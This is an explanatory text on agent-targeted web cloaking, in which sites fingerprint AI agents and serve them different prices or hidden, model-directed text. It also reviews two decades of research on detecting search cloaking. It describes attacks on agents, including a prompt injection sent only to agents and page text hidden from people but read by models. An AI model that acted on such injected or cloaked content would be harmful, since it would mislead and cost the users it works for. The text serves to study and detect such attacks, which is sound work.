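# How autonomous agents can detect when they are shown something different from what people see

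## How one address can show two different things

A web address leads to a program on a server rather than to a fixed document. Each time a browser or other client requests the address, the program builds a response, and it can build a different one for the next client. Cloaking means serving different content at the same address depending on who appears to be asking. Website owners have used it on search engines for two decades, often to win a high ranking for a page that searchers would not have chosen.

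AI agents are a newer audience. These programs, built on language models, open web pages for a person, read them and report back, and some also fill in forms and buy things. In agent-targeted cloaking, a site gives the agent content that it would not give the person the agent works for. The opportunities for this are growing quickly. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of websites, saw page fetching by AI services at users' request grow more than fifteenfold during 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that bots of all kinds had passed half of web traffic, more than a year before Cloudflare's chief executive had expected. It also cited a count by the security firm HUMAN in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, though the size of that figure probably reflects the tiny starting point as much as the present level.

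In a hypothetical case, Mara asks her assistant to book a double room at the Harbour Hotel for Friday. The assistant opens the hotel's page, sees a price of €180 and books the room. If Mara had opened the same address on her own laptop, she would have seen a price of €150.

### What a server learns from one request

The assistant's request reaches the hotel's server in stages, and the server can tell visitors apart at every one of them.

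When a machine connects, the server first receives its network address, which it needs to send the reply. Anyone can look up which company runs an address. Mara's laptop is on a home line, while an assistant that runs in the cloud is probably in a data centre. The network location a request comes from is called its vantage. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites and sent people, older kinds of bot and six AI agents to them. ChatGPT Agent always arrived from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union. Two other cloud agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, arrived through 35 and 34 networks respectively, because their makers route traffic through household connections. Agents that ran on the user's machine had the user's address.

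Next, the two machines agree on encryption. The client first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and protocol extensions it supports. The contents and order of that list depend on the software, so Firefox, Chrome and a simple download script each send a different one. ChatGPT Agent offered 28 encryption methods and only 12 extensions, and the resulting signature matched no other tool in the study. An agent that drives the user's own copy of Chrome reveals much less at this step, because its list is usually the same as Chrome's.

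The client then sends the request itself, a few lines of text that name the page and describe the client. One of these lines, the User-Agent string, gives the client's name. OpenAI uses several names, such as GPTBot for the crawler that collects training material and ChatGPT-User for visits that a user's question sets off. An agent that announces itself by name is a declared agent. Any client can write anything in that line, so OpenAI also publishes network addresses for its bots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how its cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which a site can check against a public key. A declared agent whose identity a site can check, by address or by signature, is a verified fetcher.

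The same few lines carry cookies, small labels that a site stores in a browser on one visit and gets back on the next. Mara's browser might return a cookie that marks her as a repeat guest, which a fresh browser in a data centre would not have. Whether an agent has her cookies also depends on its design. Claude for Chrome runs as an extension inside the user's browser and can use her cookies, while Crawl4AI and BrowserUse start with an empty session unless someone configures them otherwise.

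The server receives all of this before it sends any of the page. If the page contains scripts, the server can learn more. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary chat assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity) out of their main tests because these typically download a page's code without running it, which makes them trivial to spot. A client that does run scripts will reveal its screen size, its number of processor cores, how it answers requests for permissions, and often a flag that automation software sets in the browser. In the study, only ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels.

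Behaviour comes last because it takes time to observe. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists synthetic mouse movements and instantaneous form filling among the signs of an agent.

A visitor's fingerprint combines network, protocol, browser and behaviour signals. Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the kind of visitor from the first three. The classifiers were right 60% of the time using network information alone, 45% using the encryption message, 93% using the browser's characteristics, and 99% using all three. The 99% is probably too high for real traffic, because the study covered only 1,370 visits and all the human browsing came from two Linux machines, whereas real visitors are far more varied. But a hotel that wants to cloak has an easier task than the classifiers did, because it only has to tell agents from people, not Skyvern from BrowserUse. A declared agent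 identifies itself in the first few lines of text it sends.

The HTTP standard allows a server to choose among versions of a page based on the client's network address or parts of its User-Agent string. Under the standard, whether different requests get the same content depends entirely on the program that generates the responses. The encryption behind a browser's padlock does not help the client detect a difference, because it lets the client confirm which server it has reached, and both pages come from the Harbour Hotel's server. The standard treats whatever response the server determines to be most appropriate for a request as authoritative, so the €180 page is as authoritative as the €150 one.

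### Different data, or the same data read differently

There are two quite different ways for Mara's assistant to end up with €180.

In one case, the server sends the assistant different data. The assistant's page displays a room price of €180, while Mara's displays €150 in the same place. A view is what a particular client receives from an address at a particular time, and here the two views differ. Anyone who compared them would quickly find the discrepancy, but someone with only the assistant's view would find nothing odd on screen or in the code.

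In the other, the server sends everyone the same file, but the person and the machine read different parts of it. Web pages contain text that never appears on screen, such as programmers' comments, descriptions of images and labels for search engines. The hotel could show €150 on screen and hide a line in the code that gives the price as €180. Mara's browser receives that line but does not display it. An assistant that works from the code may well read it, while one that works from screenshots will not. SecurityWeek, reporting on Google DeepMind's catalogue of attacks on agents, describes this as a gap between what people see rendered and what machines parse.

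The two cases need different detectors, and each misses the other case. When a site sends different data to different visitors, an agent can detect it with a comparison fetch, which requests the same page again under another identity, with another browser or from another network location. This finds nothing when everyone gets the same file. When an agent and a person read the same data differently, a rendering comparison can detect it by checking the text in the page's code against what appears when a browser draws the page. This needs only one download, but it finds nothing when the false price is visible on the drawn page.

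The distinction matters in practice because most text that addresses AI systems is served to everyone. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched popular websites using the names of AI agents and of an ordinary browser. They found 77 sites whose pages contained phrases typical of text aimed at a model, and 76 of those sites served the same text to the browser. A developer who only compared the fetches would have missed nearly all of this text.

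A site can also combine the two methods. Zychlinski demonstrated an attack in which a server recognises the agent and sends only it a page containing a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Scripts can make the two methods harder to separate. Everyone may receive the same initial file, containing a script that examines the browser and then requests a price from the server. The differences arrive in the response to that second request, so a detector that saves only the first file will miss them.

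### Honest reasons for a difference

Suppose Mara's assistant did make a comparison fetch and got €150 the second time. The hotel quite possibly hasn't cheated. The last cheap room may have sold in the minute between the two requests. The hotel may charge different rates in different countries, and the assistant's data centre may not be in Mara's. Mara may be a member whose cookie gets her a discount. Or the hotel may be testing two prices on randomly chosen visitors, with the assistant in one group and Mara in the other.

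Sites often send different content from the same address. They send one layout to phones and another to desktop computers, compress the same page differently for different browsers, translate it, personalise it, rotate the advertisements and stamp it with the time. Servers label some of these differences. As http.dev explains, a server that chooses between mobile and desktop versions by User-Agent string adds the header "Vary: User-Agent", mainly so that systems that store copies of pages do not send a phone the desktop version. The header is a useful hint to a detector that a difference is routine, but it is weak evidence of honesty because a cloaking site can add it just as easily.

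Some sites have honest reasons to send bots a different version of a page. Many modern pages arrive nearly empty and scripts then fill them in, so a crawler that runs no scripts would find nothing to read. Site owners have dealt with this by sending such crawlers a finished copy. Google does not count that as cloaking as long as the copy is similar to what users get. Its spam policy forbids cloaking, which it defines as showing users and search engines different content with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead people. One of its examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and users a page about discount drugs.

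A policy can reasonably include intent, and reviewers at a search company can form a view about it. A detector can't measure intent and can only compare two pages, so the definition used here suits it better: cloaking is showing content that depends on who requests it. Finding deception is therefore a separate step from finding cloaking. The first researchers on search cloaking already distinguished syntactic cloaking, which is any difference in content, from semantic cloaking, which is a difference in meaning.

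Even the narrower question of whether the content depends on who is asking is hard to answer, because pages often differ between two fetches by the same kind of client. The amount of this difference is called a page's churn. When Chen and colleagues compared the text of pages without correcting for churn, two fetches by the same Chrome browser differed enough to raise a flag on 7.2% of sites, while fetches under the names of AI agents raised one on 7.7 to 8.9%. Most of the agent flags would therefore have appeared even if no site had treated agents differently. A detector built that way has a high false-positive rate, the share of honest pages that it wrongly flags, and a person who got its warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

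If the assistant saw a foreign rate, Mara was overcharged €30 by her own standards, even if nobody intended it. It may therefore be useful for a user to know about any difference in the price, dates or terms first, and consider the motive later.

### Why one view is not enough

The assistant can't always tell that something is wrong by looking carefully at the €180 page. The most common form of special treatment is a plain refusal, which an agent can recognize because it gets an error message instead of a page. On the popular sites that Chen and colleagues tested, a client identifying itself as ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser on 74%, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Of the forms of treatment they distinguish, they count only refusal as visible to the agent. A page that has been shortened, replaced or added to still looks like an ordinary page.

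A second, honest hotel might charge everyone €180 and send the assistant the same file as the Harbour, with the same photograph, listed price and checkout total. Any test the assistant applies to that file must give the same result for both hotels, so a test that flags the Harbour also flags the honest hotel. This is true whether a person or a language model reads the file, however good the model is.

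The argument covers only false pages that are consistent. A careless site might leave €150 in a caption, and the assistant could notice the mismatch. A price of €18,000 would also raise suspicion, but only because the assistant already knows roughly what hotels cost. If the false price is plausible and the same throughout the page, the assistant has neither clue.

Requesting a page again in the same way does not help the assistant much, because a server that sorts visitors by fingerprint will put the same fingerprint in the same group. When Chen and colleagues returned four to five days later to pages that had looked altered under an AI agent's name, 90% of the alterations were still there. The second request has to come from a client that the server treats as a different visitor.

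### The missing witness

Search engines faced the same problem, but searchers helped them detect it. A searcher who clicked on a result for travel destinations and landed on a page selling drugs could see that the page did not match the engine's description, even if she knew nothing about cloaking. Some searchers complained, and Google still invites such reports and uses them to improve its automated detection.

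Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no such witness. Mara sees only the assistant's message that the Harbour has a double room on Friday for €180 and that it's booked. Only the assistant read the page, and its message accurately describes what it read.

Mara could open the hotel's site herself, but this check is less useful than it seems, because the bad page now goes to the machine and anyone who comes to inspect gets the respectable one. Search spam did the reverse, showing the respectable page to the crawler and the bad one to people, who could therefore notice it. Mara would find a normal hotel site with a room at €150. She would probably decide that her assistant had misread the price, since language models do get figures wrong, and nothing on the page would suggest otherwise.

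## Comparing a crawler's copy with a browser's copy, 2005 to 2011

Search engines could look for cloaking by downloading a page as a crawler, downloading it again as a browser, and comparing the two copies. In 2005 Baoning Wu and Brian Davison, at Lehigh University, tried this on 250,000 pages. They sent some requests under the name of Google's crawler and others under the name of Internet Explorer, which only requires changing the User-Agent string. The comparison was difficult because pages can also change between requests without cloaking, as when a news site adds a headline.

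So Wu and Davison also measured how much each page changed on its own. They downloaded a second copy as the crawler, a day after the first, and counted the words that differed between the two. They treated a page as suspicious only if the browser's copy differed from the crawler's by more than that. The 2026 measurements of AI agents also rely on the idea of using a page's own changes as the baseline.

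### Why two copies are not enough

Suppose two hotels each have a web page of only five words. The Harbour Hotel gives every browser a price of 150 and every crawler a price of 180. The Bay Hotel treats everyone alike, but it is testing two prices and picks one at random for each request. Both hotels also rotate a perk at the end of the page. Four downloads, with B for browser and C for crawler, might come out like this:

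| Download | Harbour Hotel (cloaks) | Bay Hotel (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | hotel, double, room, 150, parking | hotel, double, room, 150, parking |
| C1 | hotel, double, room, 180, breakfast | hotel, double, room, 180, breakfast |
| B2 | hotel, double, room, 150, breakfast | hotel, double, room, 180, sauna |
| C2 | hotel, double, room, 180, sauna | hotel, double, room, 150, parking |

The first two rows are the same for both hotels, so no comparison of B1 with C1 can tell the hotels apart, but the later downloads can.

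The Harbour's two crawler copies differ by two words (breakfast and sauna), while its first browser and crawler copies differ by four. The three-copy rule treats the Harbour as suspicious because the second difference is larger. The Bay passes because both differences are four words.

Wu and Davison applied a stricter rule to a second set of pages, using two crawler copies and two browser copies of each page. The rule assumes that a cloaking site consistently sends one version to crawlers and another to browsers. A page's score is the number of words that appear in both crawler copies and neither browser copy, plus the number that appear in both browser copies and neither crawler copy. The Harbour scores two, for "180" and "150", and the Bay scores zero.

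In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and David Chickering, at Microsoft, turned the same comparison into a ratio. They measured the difference between two copies as a share of all the words in both, so that long pages would not look worse than short ones. They then divided the smaller of the two crawler-browser differences by the larger of the crawler-crawler and browser-browser differences. The ratio is 2 for the Harbour (0.4 divided by 0.2) and 1 for the Bay (0.4 divided by 0.4).

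A page that treats browsers and crawlers alike can still fail these tests by chance. If the Bay's two prices are equally likely, one time in eight it will show one price to both browser requests and the other to both crawler requests, as the Harbour does. Wu and Davison gave the example of a page that displays one of four pictures at random. With two copies under each name, such a page would produce at least one false "consistent difference" about 23% of the time. A third copy under each name would reduce that to about 5%, but would require six downloads per page.

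They dealt with this instead by ignoring any page with a score of eight words or fewer. In the small samples they checked by hand, only 30 to 40% of these pages were cloaking, compared with 90% of pages with scores of 9 to 16 words and all pages with scores above 16.

The threshold suits search spam, because a spammer who wants to rank for many queries adds dozens of keywords. It would miss the Harbour, because a false price changes only one word in each copy.

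Wu and Davison estimated that about 3% of the 250,000 pages, which came from search results and the pages linked to them, cloaked in some way. In the second set, which contained 47,170 top results for 257 popular queries, the four-copy rule flagged 4,083 pages, or about 9%. The two figures come from different pages and different methods, so the gap is only weak evidence that popular queries attract more cloaking.

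### Any difference, and a difference that deceives

Most of these pages were not obviously improper. They counted as syntactic cloaking, which requires only that the crawler and the browser receive different content. Wu and Davison used the term semantic cloaking only for differences in meaning likely to deceive a search engine's ranking algorithm.

Some syntactic cloaking helps search engines. Many sites put a session identifier in each link to track visitors but leave it out for crawlers. If they left it in, the page would appear to have changed every time the crawler visited. Other sites omit advertising links from the crawler's copy, which is useful to an engine that treats links as votes for a page.

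Wu and Davison read 100 of the 4,083 flagged pages and judged 33 to be semantic cloaking and 35 to be acceptable. They could not decide about the other 32, even with both copies to compare. One kind of site that was hard to judge sent crawlers a full page and browsers a login form. A detector that treated every difference as semantic cloaking would have been wrong about 35 of the 68 pages they could classify.

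### A filter, four copies and a classifier

The four-copy method was impractical for a search engine, which would have had to fetch four copies of billions of pages. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) addressed this with a two-step system, which was also the first published attempt to detect deceptive cloaking automatically.

The first step compares one copy fetched as a crawler with one fetched as a browser, only to discard pages that are clearly innocent. Discarding just the identical pairs would have left too many pages, because earlier research had found that about a fifth of web pages changed on every visit. Spammers usually give the crawler more words than the browser, so the filter keeps a page as a candidate if the crawler's copy has more than three words that the browser's copy lacks, ignoring any word that contains a digit. Wu and Davison also designed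 a version of the filter for links, but at the same threshold it caught nothing that the word version had missed.

Each remaining candidate then gets two more downloads, making the full order browser, crawler, browser, crawler (or the same with the crawler first). Wu and Davison kept the order for consistency, but alternating also prevents a single page update from looking like cloaking. If both browser copies came first, an update halfway through would leave old text in both browser copies and new text in both crawler copies, and the site would look like a cloaker.

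The system computes 162 features from the four copies. Some describe a single copy, such as the number of words, the number of links to other sites, and whether it contains a form or a script. Others compare copies fetched under the same name, to capture churn, or under different names, to capture cloaking. Few features depend on the page's subject, so the classifier can work on subjects absent from its training data. The classifier is a support vector machine, a standard method that finds the best boundary between two groups of examples. It was trained on 1,285 hand-labelled pages, 539 of which used semantic cloaking. Averaged over five random splits into training and test pages, 93% of the pages it flagged used semantic cloaking (precision), and it flagged 85% of the pages that used it (recall).

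The strongest signs that a site was deceiving crawlers were extra keywords, descriptions and titles in the response header, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page. Many spammers at the time stuffed the header with popular search terms for crawlers only. The strongest signs that a site was honest were a stylesheet or copyright notice that appeared in both copies, since a site that swaps the whole page tends to swap these too.

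Wu and Davison then ran the system on 4.4 million pages from the Open Directory Project, a volunteer-compiled directory of websites. The filter left about 365,000 candidates, so the run needed roughly 9.5 million downloads instead of the 17.5 million needed to fetch four copies of every page. The classifier flagged 46,806 pages. After checking 400 candidates by hand, they estimated that just over 1% of the directory's pages used semantic cloaking. Accuracy in that check was close to the earlier figures (91.5% precision, 82.7% recall), even though the classifier had been trained on a different set of pages. But all 400 had already passed the filter, so the check could not detect cloaking that the filter had missed.

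They expected spammers to read the paper, but argued that a spammer could get past the filter only by limiting the additions to a handful of keywords, which would hardly be worth the trouble. That seems right for search spam. But the method would miss a hotel that shows an agent a price €30 higher, because the hotel has to change only one number, and the filter deletes words with digits before it compares the copies.

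### Which searches attracted cloaking

Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, credit Chellapilla and Chickering with finding that cloaking is more common in search results for lucrative queries. The two Microsoft researchers took the 5,000 most popular queries on their company's search engine and the 5,000 that earned it the most from advertisements. They collected the top 200 results for each query from three engines, and found cloaking on about 10% of results for the lucrative queries and 6% for the popular ones.

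The 100 most affected queries in each list had on average ten times as much cloaking as the other 4,900, so a search engine that can download only a limited number of pages could start with those queries.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of query. Among pages that still differed after four downloads, 98.5% of those from lucrative queries were spam, against 73% of those from popular queries. Because these rates were so high, Chellapilla and Chickering got their best balance of precision and recall by setting the threshold on their ratio to zero, which flagged every page that still differed. This rule would also have flagged the Bay Hotel's legitimate page, but it worked because few pages like that turned up among the results they sampled. A flag from the same detector is much weaker evidence of spam on a part of the web where most differences are innocent.

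They also limited the number of downloads by stopping early. About 70 to 75% of pages were identical in the first two downloads and needed no further ones, and another 13.5% had identical text after the code was removed. The method averaged 2.1 downloads per page, barely more than the two-copy comparison, which cannot distinguish cloaking from ordinary page changes.

### Pages that check how the visitor arrived

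These comparisons work only if a program that calls itself a browser gets what a person would get, and by 2006 that was no longer a safe assumption. When someone clicks a link, the browser's request normally includes a line called the referrer, which tells the new site which page the link was on. In *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, Wang and Ma (2006) studied sites that used the referrer to tell searchers from investigators. These sites showed spam to visitors who clicked through from a search engine and something harmless to those who typed the address directly.

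One address on a University of Virginia website returned three different responses, depending on the visitor. The crawler got a page stuffed with keywords, people who clicked through from search results got a page of drug advertisements, and direct visitors got a message that the page did not exist. Other sites told direct visitors that the page had already been removed for abuse, or sent them to Google. Some sent them to what was very probably a fake spam-reporting service, which asked for their name and email address.

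A test that requested these pages directly would have compared the crawler's copy with the decoy. It would usually have found a difference, but it would not have revealed the advertisements or which site was behind them.

The simplest way for spammers to check where a visitor had come from was to have the server read the referrer line, but a detection program can easily forge that line. Some sites therefore ran a script in the visitor's browser to read the referrer there. Anyone could read that script, so others had it send the referrer back to the server, which chose the page to show without revealing how. More careful spammers also recognised the queries that investigators use, such as a search restricted to a single site, and showed the decoy to anyone who arrived that way.

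Wang and Ma used one method instead of countering each trick separately. Their scanner guessed the spammer's target search terms from the suspect page's address, ran that search, inserted a link to the page into the results, and clicked it, so the browser sent a genuine referrer. The scanner also visited the page directly and compared the two visits.

The method compared where the browser ended up and ignored the words on the page. This avoids most false alarms from ordinary page changes, because a legitimate page may change its headlines every minute but seldom sends visitors to a different website. The exceptions were mainly sites that rotated their destinations to spread traffic, and a second round of visits removed some of those. On 736 pages that human reviewers had identified as spam, the first round flagged 53 and the second ruled out two. A manual check found one false alarm among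 the remaining 51, so at least 6.8% of the spam pages were using click-through cloaking.

They also used the method to look for more cloaked pages, starting from a known spam page and testing sites hosted at neighbouring network addresses. In five such searches they found 11,973 cloaked pages leading to 241 hidden destinations.

Wang and Ma could treat a difference as near-proof of spam because, they reasoned, good websites have no reason to send searchers and direct visitors to different places. That reasoning holds fairly well for differences based on the referrer, but sites have many honest reasons to treat an AI agent differently from a person.

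### Five months of tracking

Most early studies took a single snapshot, so they could not show how long cloaking lasted or how quickly search engines reacted. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a crawler called Dagger to measure both. From March to August 2011, it examined more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. It searched for trending terms every four hours and for a fixed list of 230 pharmaceutical terms once a day.

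Dagger fetched each result three times: as a user who had clicked through from the search engine, as Google's crawler, and as a user who had not clicked through. The third fetch helped to classify the cloaking but was not needed to detect it. That left two copies, and with thousands of pages to get through every few hours, Wang and colleagues did not repeat them to measure churn. They used three cheaper checks in sequence:

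- They discarded pages whose two copies had nearly the same text, with a difference of 10% or less. This removed almost 90% of the pages.
- They compared the user's copy with the snippet, the few lines of a page that a search engine prints under its link. If enough of the snippet appeared in the user's copy, they discarded the page. This removed 56% of what was left.
- They compared the structure of the two copies, meaning the arrangement of headings, tables and other elements in the code. A blog's text may change daily while its layout stays put for months.

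The snippet is useful because it shows what the search engine's real crawler received when visiting from the engine's own network address, and it is already included in the search results.

In hand-checked samples, 9.1% of the pages that Dagger flagged on Google and 12% of those on Yahoo were benign, though they too sent different content to users and crawlers. The Harbour Hotel would again have gone undetected, at the first check, because one changed price is far less than 10% of a normal page.

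Up to early May, about 1.1% of Google's top 100 results for trending searches were cloaked, compared with 0.8% of Yahoo's and 0.25% of Bing's. For pharmaceutical searches over the whole period, the figures were 9.4%, 7.7% and 4.0%. The worst query, "viagra 50mg canada", had 61% of its Google results cloaked, while the median pharmaceutical query had 7%. According to Wang and colleagues, cloaking was more common in pharmaceutical results because people search for the same drugs every month, which gives spammers time to push their pages up the rankings, whereas a trending topic may be gone in a day.

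Search engines reacted faster to cloaking in trending searches than in pharmaceutical ones. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending searches dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. The comparison matters because some cloaked pages may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to cloaking. For pharmaceutical searches, 30% of the cloaked results had dropped out of Google after two days, and only 10% had dropped out of Yahoo. The pages lasted longer than their listings, and more than 80% were still cloaking a week later. Most cloaked results stayed high in the rankings for about 12 hours, which Wang and colleagues thought was probably long enough to be profitable.

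### The network address problem

None of the researchers could send requests from Google's network. A site that checks the network address will recognise a false Googlebot, whatever User-Agent string it sends. Wu and Davison accepted this limit and described their counts as lower bounds. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), a detection paper, lists this limit as the first drawback of the earlier heuristic methods.

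Wang and colleagues argued that address checks hardly mattered for the scams they were after. A site that detects a crawler posing as Google's can send it the scam page, which risks exposing the scam to security companies. It can send the keyword page, which makes the check pointless. Or it can send something harmless, which will still differ from the scam page that users get. They tested this on 20,000 cloaked pages by fetching them again through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's addresses. More than half of the pages checked the address, and Dagger had caught all of those, but the sample seems to have consisted of pages that Dagger had already flagged, which weakens the test.

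The argument holds for search, where the bad page goes to people, but not for agent-targeted cloaking, where it goes to the machine. If the Harbour Hotel notices that a researcher's program is posing as an AI agent because it connects from the wrong address, the hotel can send it the ordinary €150 page that Mara gets. The two copies then match, and the comparison misses the cloaking.

Repeated copies have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues describe repeat cloaking, in which a site identifies returning visitors by a cookie or network address and shows the scam only on the first visit. Suppose the Harbour quotes an agent €180 once and €150 on every later request. No price appears in both of the agent's copies but neither of the browser's, so the four-copy rule attributes the €180 to churn. The control works only if the server does not link the requests.

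### What search engines could take for granted

Wu and Davison could wait a day for a second set of copies, and Dagger went back to its pages for a week. The researchers had this time because a search engine that identifies a cloaked page can still remove it and protect everyone who searches later. Mara's assistant, however, has to decide before it books the room, because a correct answer the next morning may only help her ask for a refund.

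Their downloads also had no side effects, since fetching a public page four times only uses some bandwidth. An agent, however, is often signed in to an account or halfway through a form, and the page it needs to check may exist only at that point. Repeating the steps that led there could reserve a second room or place a second order.

The researchers also had a copy they could treat as the one people saw. Spammers made money only when people saw the scam, so they had to show it to any visitor that looked enough like a searcher, and a program with the right User-Agent string and referrer usually passed. The Harbour Hotel, by contrast, makes its extra €30 from the agent and has no need to show a person anything unusual. A program in a data centre that calls itself Chrome may not get the page Mara would see at home.

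## Trained classifiers against commercial cloaking software and phishing kits, 2016 to 2025

By the mid-2010s, site owners could buy software to distinguish automated visitors from people. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Cloak of Visibility*, searched underground forums for cloaking packages, ranked them by how often members discussed them, and acquired the ten most popular. Prices ran from $167 to $13,188. Some packages were plugins for WordPress blogs, while others included a modified version of Nginx, a program that many large websites use to answer requests.

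The researchers took the packages apart to see how they identified crawlers, and built a detector to get past every check they found. Five of the six researchers worked at Google, and an agreement with the company let the team send requests from its network, which the researchers of 2005 to 2011 could not do.

### What the packages checked

All six of the most sophisticated packages compared the visitor's network address with a list of known crawlers, read the User-Agent string, and checked whether the visitor had come from a search engine. Other checks were less common:

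| Check | Packages (of six) | What gives a crawler away |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name of the network address | 4 | The name contains a word such as "google" |
| Country | 4 | The visitor is outside the countries the owner chose |
| Scripts | 3 | The visitor does not run them |
| Search terms | 2 | The visitor did not search for the expected words |
| Repeat visits | 2 | The same address comes back within 24 hours |
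| Order of actions | 2 | The visitor opens the second page without having just clicked on the first |

The repeat-visit check is the repeat cloaking that Wang and colleagues described in 2011. The last check works because crawlers tend to queue links and follow them later, perhaps from another machine, whereas a person clicks within a minute or two.

Cloakers could also subscribe to a list of crawler addresses for $350 a year. The seller updated it twice a day, and at the time it held 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to Bing, Yahoo and Google. Subscribers could have their software report every visitor's address and request headers to the seller, which helped the seller find new crawlers. Another package came with a fixed list of more than 51 million addresses. It covered 30 security companies, many hosting companies, universities such as MIT, and the entire networks of some internet providers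 that security companies used, so a cloaker using the list would also turn away those providers' ordinary customers.

The lists had gaps. Invernizzi and colleagues later learned that some of the sites they had crawled used the subscription list, but the list had never identified the addresses they had crawled from. None of the packages included checks of finer browser details such as installed fonts, although academic researchers had already shown that these could identify a browser. Invernizzi and colleagues thought the developers had no reason to add them while simpler checks still worked.

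### Thirty-three visits to each page

The detector visited every page as 11 different clients, each a combination of browser, network and behaviour. Three identified as Googlebot and connected from Google's network. Six identified as Chrome and connected from Google's commercial cloud. These six differed in whether they used a full browser or a simple download program, presented as a phone or a desktop computer, and appeared to arrive from a search. The last two clients imitated people most closely. One was a desktop browser on the researchers' home connections, and the other was a mobile browser on the AT&T and Verizon phone networks.

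To pass the referrer check, the program opened a Google search page, added a link to the suspect site and clicked it, much as Wang and Ma's scanner had done. To get plausible search terms, it first fetched the page as Googlebot and took the three most frequent words, because spammers fill the crawler's copy with the words they expect searchers to type. For sites that waited for a click, it clicked the largest element on the page, then the next largest, until something loaded. It deleted all cookies between visits.

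Each client fetched the page three times, making 33 visits in all. The program then compared the copies in several ways:

- For text, it removed spaces and punctuation and slid a window along the page four characters at a time. It condensed all these fragments into a 64-bit signature called a simhash, designed so that similar texts get similar signatures. The number of bits that differ between two signatures indicates how different the texts are.
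- For structure, it compared the building blocks of the page's code and the addresses of the embedded images.
- For appearance, it counted the pixels that differed between two screenshots.
- For topics, it extracted up to ten subjects from the text and up to ten from the screenshot, using an image-recognition network for the latter. This helped when a page had new wording but the same subject.
- For network requests, it compared the other addresses that the browser contacted while loading the page, including any redirects.

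The program also corrected every measure for churn by dividing the difference between two clients by the average difference among the three copies fetched by the same client. If a news site's text signatures differ by 6 bits between two visits by the same browser, and by 6 bits between the browser and Googlebot, the ratio is 1 and the difference is probably churn. If a shop's signatures differ by 2 bits within a client and 30 bits between clients, the ratio is 15, which is hard to explain by churn.

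This extends the idea behind the four-copy method, but uses a classifier instead of a fixed threshold. The classifier received the ratios and the raw differences for the pairs of clients, and learned from labelled examples which combinations indicated cloaking. It combined the answers of many decision trees, each built from partly random questions about the measurements.

This detector would very likely miss the Harbour Hotel's false price too, because the price changes only four of the page's four-character fragments, and the page may have thousands.

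### How well it worked

Invernizzi and colleagues trained the classifier on 94,946 pages. About 75,000 came from a list of the million most popular websites, and the team assumed that these pages did not cloak. The other 20,000 or so came from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods, which earlier researchers had identified as cloaking against Google's crawler.

In repeated tests on pages held back from training, the classifier labeled 95.5% of pages correctly. It caught 82% of the cloaking shops and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites. The accuracy figure is less informative than the other two because 79% of the pages were labeled honest, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 79% accurate.

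They also tried grouping pages without labelled examples, which would be useful if cloakers changed their techniques faster than people could label new pages. This method was 84.6% accurate, not much better than flagging nothing. It caught 61% of the cloaking shops, but its false-positive rate was 9.7%, more than ten times that of the trained classifier.

Many of the false alarms had ordinary causes. Some sites changed their pages between visits, because the researchers had set no time limit for completing all 33. Some pages had not finished loading when the program took its screenshot. Cloudflare's protection against attacks sometimes showed the crawler a "checking your browser" page, which the classifier misclassified as a cloaker's decoy. A few alarms were correct, because popular sites were carrying advertisements that cloaked, probably without the sites' knowledge.

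Most of the misses came from unstable shops. When a shop returned errors at random, its pages differed as much between two visits by one client as between visits by two clients, so the ratio stayed low. The researchers found no sign that shops did this on purpose, but a cloaker could do it to avoid detection. Some of the shops counted as misses had already closed, and others turned out not to cloak, so the true miss rate was probably below 18%.

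No single comparison was enough. Comparing page structure worked best alone, but removing it from the full system hurt performance the least, presumably because the other measures captured much of the same information. Removing the screenshots caused the most misses.

To reduce the 33 visits needed per page, Invernizzi and colleagues removed clients one at a time until they found the smallest useful set. The detector still performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network and without the text comparison. Removing more doubled the number of cloaking pages it missed, but false positives stayed fairly low even with only a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Googlebot, connecting from Google's network and the cloud. These clients still had to click, take screenshots and make repeat visits. Any smaller set doubled the false-positive rate. Home connections were not essential in 2016,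 but the researchers advised repeating the test regularly in case cloakers improved.

### Cloaking in search results and advertisements

They then ran the detector on 135,577 unlabelled pages. It found cloaking on 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury brands, and on 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. They chose these subjects because cloakers favour them, so the figures are a poor guide to how common cloaking is on the web as a whole.

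Checking whether the visitor could run scripts mattered more than the older checks. About 50% of the cloaked advertisements and 22% of the cloaked search results relied on it. In their conference slides, Invernizzi and colleagues estimate that a detector varying only the network address, User-Agent string and referrer would catch about a fifth of the cloaking.

Sites had also changed how they delivered the hidden content. About 61% of the cloaked advertisements altered the page itself, compared with 22% of the cloaked search results. Wang and Ma's scanner would miss these changes because it compared only where the browser ended up. When limited to redirects, the new detector raised almost no false alarms but missed less obvious cloaking, such as a page that replaces a single image.

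### How many flags are right

A false-positive rate of 0.9% sounds low, but whether a flag deserves belief also depends on how common cloaking is. Suppose the detector checks 100,000 pages, first among high-risk search results and then in a part of the web where only one page in a thousand cloaks:

| | 11.7% of pages cloak | 0.1% of pages cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaking pages | 11,700 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (82%) | 9,594 | 82 |
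| Honest pages | 88,300 | 99,900 |
| Wrongly flagged (0.9%) | 795 | 899 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 8% |

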